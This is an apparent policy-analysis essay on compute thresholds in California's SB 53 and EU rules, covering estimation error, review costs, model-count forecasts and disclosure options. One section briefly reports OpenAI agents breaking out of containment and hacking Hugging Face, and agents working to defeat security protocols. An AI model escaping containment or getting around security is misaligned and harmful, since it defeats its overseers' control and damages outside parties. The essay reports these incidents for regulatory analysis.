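A compute–capability fit can help legislators choose a threshold. They also want to know how many models it will cover, which depends on the spread of compute across the industry. Once the law is in force, somebody has to establish whether a particular model is over the threshold, which depends only on that model's own compute, and its developer has the records. Uncertainty in public estimates therefore makes little difference to whether a developer knows its own duties, but it does matter for choosing the threshold, forecasting its coverage and checking a developer's answer from outside.

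### What each law counts

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", as quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by training with integer arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition does not mention experiments or the compute used to generate synthetic training text.

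Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. On this wording, a start-up that spends a week fine-tuning another company's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model falls outside the law. Epoch AI includes the original training in its compute estimate for a fine-tuned model, so an entry above 10^26 FLOP in its database does not always mean that the developer has duties under SB 53.

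According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The most demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, these companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standard for what the framework must contain.

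The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its compute total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. The EU total includes compute used to generate synthetic data, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. For Microsoft's Phi-4, that compute came to about a quarter of the amount used for pretraining. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another quarter of that to generate its training text, the EU total would be about 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Epoch AI, which leaves out synthetic data, would list the same model at 9 × 10^24.

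Developers' own figures are also inexact. As with Gopher, the choice of counting method can change a total by about a quarter, so a model at 9 × 10^25 by one method could be at 1.1 × 10^26 by another. SB 53 also covers developers who have only started training a frontier model, when the total is still only planned. But these uncertainties affect only models close to the threshold, whereas a Likely estimate could be off by a factor of ten.

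### Choosing the amount

Suppose a legislator wants to cover models that score at least 130 on the invented index from the first section. The true line through the five models reaches 130 at 10^25 FLOP, while the flatter line, fitted to the faulty estimates, reaches it at 3.2 × 10^25. For a score of 140, the figures are 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP respectively. Random error in the estimates would therefore lead the legislator to set the threshold three to ten times too high. Leaving release dates out of the fit makes the slope too steep, which can lead to a threshold that is too low.

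Even with exact compute figures, a compute threshold would not cleanly separate models by capability. If the right threshold for a score of 130 is 10^25 FLOP and the real scatter in scores is seven points, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have an 8% chance of scoring above 130. A model trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a 24% chance of scoring below 130.

The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls as methods improve, by a factor of between 2.7 and 20 a year on Ho and colleagues' fitted slopes. A threshold set at 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 3.7 × 10^25 after a year at the slow rate, or 5 × 10^24 at the fast rate, to cover the same capability. Regular reviews of the threshold help, but reviewers who rely on public estimates could disagree by a factor of seven about how far to lower it.

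### Checking one model from outside

An outsider with an estimate and a confidence grade can calculate the chance that a model is over a line T:

P(C > T) = Φ(log₁₀(estimate / T) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation implied by the grade, in orders of magnitude, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above the mean. The results below are for a public estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, treated as the median of a log-normal distribution.

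| Grade | Chance of exceeding 10^26 | Chance of exceeding 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 15% | 99% |
| Likely | 31% | 87% |
| Speculative | 37% | 78% |

The same estimate is good evidence that the model is over the EU threshold but much weaker evidence about whether it is over California's. Greater uncertainty moves the probability of being over any threshold toward 50%.

Treating the estimate as the median is reasonable if the estimator has already allowed for the typical compute of similar models. If the estimate is a noisy measurement without that adjustment, the chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP can be far lower than this implies. Suppose comparable models centre on 10^25 FLOP with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and the estimate has a classical error of the Likely size. Combining the estimate with that distribution lowers the median to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the chance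 of exceeding 10^26 from 31% to about 3%.

Policy analysts have disagreed about whether any model exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put a few models above it, including some from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets the threshold, which it describes as several orders of magnitude above the current generation. That description is wrong, because Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, less than half an order of magnitude below the threshold. It is less certain that any model had crossed it. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and an error of the Likely size would leave a 14% chance that the true value is under 10^26.

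### What each mistake costs

What a regulator should do with such a probability depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the chance that a model is over the line, M the cost of missing a model that is over it, and R the cost of reviewing one that is not. A review is worthwhile when:

p × M > (1 − p) × R

This is equivalent to p > R / (R + M). The table applies the rule to the estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

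| Cost of a miss | Review if p is above | Confident (15%) | Likely (31%) | Speculative (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a needless review | 50% | No | No | No |
| 2 times | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| 3 times | 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 times | 9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When failing to review a model above the threshold is two or three times as bad as reviewing one below it, the decision to review depends on how reliable the compute estimate is as well as on its value. Companies that disclose less would face more reviews, which seems fair, since they can end the uncertainty by disclosing the compute they used.

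The regulator will usually do best to ask the developer for the figure. If a miss is three times as bad as a needless review and the estimate is rated Likely, a regulator that doesn't ask should review the model. That review has a 69% chance of being needless, so its expected loss is 0.69 × R. An exact answer would avoid that loss, and the developer already has most of the information in its records.

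The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a threshold set too broadly subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. Under SB 53, this burden is fairly light for a developer that meets only the compute test, which only has to provide a high-level transparency report. The burden would be heavier if crossing the threshold triggered mandatory audits.

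An early draft of SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, allowed exemptions for models over the compute threshold. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a developer could get one simply by pointing out that its model was behind the frontier in hazardous capabilities. thezvi thinks critics misrepresented this provision. A later draft weakened the bill by also tying coverage to training cost, so the compute needed for coverage would have risen as chips became cheaper, even as better methods made smaller runs more capable.

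### How many models a line will cover

Errors that are equally likely to be high or low can still inflate the number of models that appear to exceed a compute threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and that ten models used 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP and forty used 3.2 × 10^25. Every model is half an order of magnitude from the threshold, so each has the same chance of being estimated on the wrong side. But four times as many models are below the threshold as above it, so more will tend to be wrongly counted above it than below it.

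| Error in the estimates | Models that appear above 10^26 | Of these, really below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Confident | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| Likely | 16.2 | 8.2 |
| Speculative | 18.7 | 11.6 |

With Likely errors, about half the models estimated to be above the threshold are actually below it. The bias reverses if most models are above the threshold, as may happen at 10^25 FLOP once nearly all leading models exceed that amount.

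These figures assume classical errors. If an estimator instead gives many undisclosed models a typical value just under the threshold, a simple count of estimates above the threshold omits all of them, even though the true compute of some will exceed it. Summing each model's probability of exceeding the threshold is then more accurate.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median; 90% interval 45 to 148). For 10^25 FLOP, the median is 165 and the 90% interval is 103 to 306. When the forecast came out in April 2025, public estimates put two models above 10^26 FLOP and about thirty above 10^25 FLOP.

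The forecast starts from the total compute used for AI, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a published projection of 3.4 and the historical rate of 6.3, with the projection weighted three times as heavily. They assume that training released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide that compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and count how many models exceed each threshold.

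The pattern comes from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. Kumar and Manning therefore regard their medians as closer to lower bounds, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. Any bias shared by Epoch AI's estimates also affects the forecast. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, overestimating every model's compute threefold would make the forecast reach each count about nine months too early.

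The number of models above a compute threshold can also differ from the number that carry legal duties. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will be available only in countries such as China, that the EU's rules for general-purpose models may not apply to image and video generators, and that developers may hold models back to avoid regulation. But companies that modify someone else's model may also acquire duties, which would raise the number.

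Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in its conservative scenario, about 30 in its median scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030 these figures rise to 61, 235 and 528. Assumptions about investment and the number of competing developers account for most of the spread. Adding the notable models that lack a compute estimate would change the projections by much less. The counts treat DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so a regulator that has to process every release separately could have considerably more work.

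A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. But a developer couldn't tell from its own records alone whether it was over the threshold, because it would also need to know the compute of the largest run, which another company may be keeping secret. If the regulator used a public estimate of that run and the estimate was three times too high, the threshold would be three times too high for every developer.

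### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack led to renewed calls for regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). California officials said that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that the incident fell outside the regulation because the regulation relied on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone.

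The officials' statement does not by itself confirm McCandlish's explanation, because an incident can also fall outside a reporting rule due to the kind of harm it caused, whatever the model's compute. If McCandlish is right, the model involved was trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 defines developers and models separately, so OpenAI could still have been a frontier developer because of a larger model such as GPT-4.5. Better public estimates would not have brought the incident under the law, because OpenAI knew its own compute.

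In September, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols and apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products. The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom presented them as a blueprint for legislation (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026), so they do not change SB 53 on their own.

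Some of the recommendations concern which companies the law covers. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project welcomes a proposal to fix the scope of existing state laws. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, agrees that heavy investment in AI research and development should qualify a company as a large frontier developer, regardless of its revenue. That change would extend the law to well-funded companies with few sales, but legislators would also have to change the compute test to cover a model like the one McCandlish describes. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on stronger rules with the legislature from January.

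SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The current compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but badly on outside verification.

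The department's recommendations could have effects beyond California. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Congress may also set a national floor for AI legislation through the FRONTIER Act, an updated federal bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Under SB 53, the department must align its definitions with any that Congress adopts, as far as they suit the state law's purposes.

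### Objections that exact figures would not answer

In their joint article, Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers argue that compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, against 48% for GPT-4o. They assume that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute, though they acknowledge that neither point is certain. Denain found a gain of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 10% more compute would add about half a point, so even an exact count of the compute would leave nearly all of the 29-point gain unexplained.

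Distillation creates a similar problem, because most rules don't count the compute used to train the larger model that a distilled model imitates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Current rules also don't count the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Legislators could add both to the definition, but according to the article, nobody has a good measure of how much each contributes to capability. Tools such as web search and coding environments improve a finished model without any further training.

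Some dangers have little to do with how capable a model is. The Carnegie Endowment reports that DeepSeek's models fall below California's compute threshold, yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicate that they are far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which acknowledge that models behind the frontier may also come to pose a catastrophic risk.

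Measurement error matters more to arguments based on the strength of the fit, such as the claim that compute no longer affects capability because the two are weakly correlated among leading models. It also matters to claims that a threshold must be lowered by a particular factor each year, or will soon cover a particular number of models. Better data could substantially change any of these conclusions.

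Supporters of thresholds can accept most of the objections and still defend compute as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. According to the joint article, developers roughly allocate compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable between companies. A filter only has to catch most of the models that deserve a closer look without catching too many others, which doesn't require ranking models accurately. This seems the best argument for compute thresholds, but it depends on where the threshold is set. McCandlish's disclosure that some models at the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP is strong evidence that 10^26 is too high for a first filter, but little evidence against a lower threshold.

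The disclosure has troubled people who want international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN points to one proposal that would let researchers publish better methods openly, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. At Vladimir_Nesov's rate of 10^21 FLOP per H100 per month, about 17,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months, and 1,700 could complete one of 10^25. If 10^25 FLOP were enough for a dangerous model, inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

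### Anthropic's proposal for a lower line

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for models from large AI developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

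Better methods alone would justify cutting the threshold tenfold after about nine months at the fastest of Ho and colleagues' fitted rates, but only after 2.3 years at the slowest. The argument based on models already below the threshold is stronger because it does not depend on those rates. Anthropic has an interest in how its rivals are regulated, but a proposal is less suspect if it burdens Anthropic's own models most.

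Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would also make it easier for outsiders to check whether today's leading models exceed it, as the probabilities for an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP show. The uncertain cases would be smaller models such as GLM-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with a grade of Likely, and which has a 55% chance of exceeding the lower threshold. Kumar and Manning's medians suggest that the lower threshold would cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028. Fewer would be covered in practice because the rule applies only to large developers, and companies that offer leading models in the EU already have to compare their totals with 10^25 FLOP.

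### Publishing the figures

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler want AI companies to be required to publish their training compute. They note that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for openness in September 2026, and argue that governments need the figures to judge how much time they will have to react. Governments would have little time if progress comes mainly from know-how rather than larger training runs.

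Exact compute totals would remove most of the flattening that errors cause in fitted slopes and let researchers test Epoch AI's intervals properly. A legal requirement would work better here than voluntary publication, because companies could not choose which models to leave out. But Ritchie and colleagues probably expect too much of the totals alone, since the selection bias that Whitfill simulated would remain.

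Publishing compute figures could plausibly help competitors, a risk McCandlish accepted because the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. Nesov revised a set of guesses about Anthropic from one upper limit, and a rival with inside knowledge of the industry could learn more about a company's models and hardware from an exact figure.

Confidential reports would show a regulator which models are over the line without giving rivals this information, but they would not help outside researchers. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to publish the band each model falls in, such as 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP or 3.2 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Using the middle of each band would give an error with a standard deviation of about 0.14 orders of magnitude, half that of a Confident estimate. Both legal lines would also fall on the edges of bands, so anyone could see which side a model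 was on. Publishing a year late would protect more commercial information and still let researchers test old estimates, but it would be too late to check new models.

### Buffer zones and capability tests

Where companies publish nothing, a regulator could ask for records whenever a public estimate falls within a buffer zone below the threshold. The regulator could base the zone's width on Epoch AI's grades, each of which describes a 90% interval. If an estimate is below the threshold by exactly its grade's factor, there is a 5% chance that the true value is above the threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the zone would start at 3.3 × 10^25 for Confident estimates, 10^25 for Likely ones and 3.2 × 10^24 for Speculative ones. DeepSeek-V3's training run used about as much compute as the last of these figures, so a zone wide enough for Speculative estimates would include many models. Developers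 could use a much narrower zone for their own planning, perhaps starting at 8 × 10^25, to allow for differences in counting methods.

A buffer zone won't catch a capable model whose true compute is well below the threshold. A capability test could, but developers can't run one before they train the model, and the results depend on token limits, prompts and contamination. On a 198-question test, a model whose true accuracy is exactly at the pass mark has about an even chance of passing. Outsiders can still test a released model, whereas they can't count its training compute.

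Pretraining loss is available earlier than most test scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not go past each one until they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that basing limits on loss has drawbacks. For example, a loss limit would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, which came from later training.

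The most practical design is probably to screen models by compute first and then test their capabilities. With a fairly low compute threshold, developers would know before training that they should expect scrutiny. Models that tested as weak could then be exempted, much as the early draft of SB 1047 allowed, and regulators could add strong models from below the threshold, as the Commission already can. Errors in public compute estimates would matter less under this design, because the threshold would determine only which models to examine.
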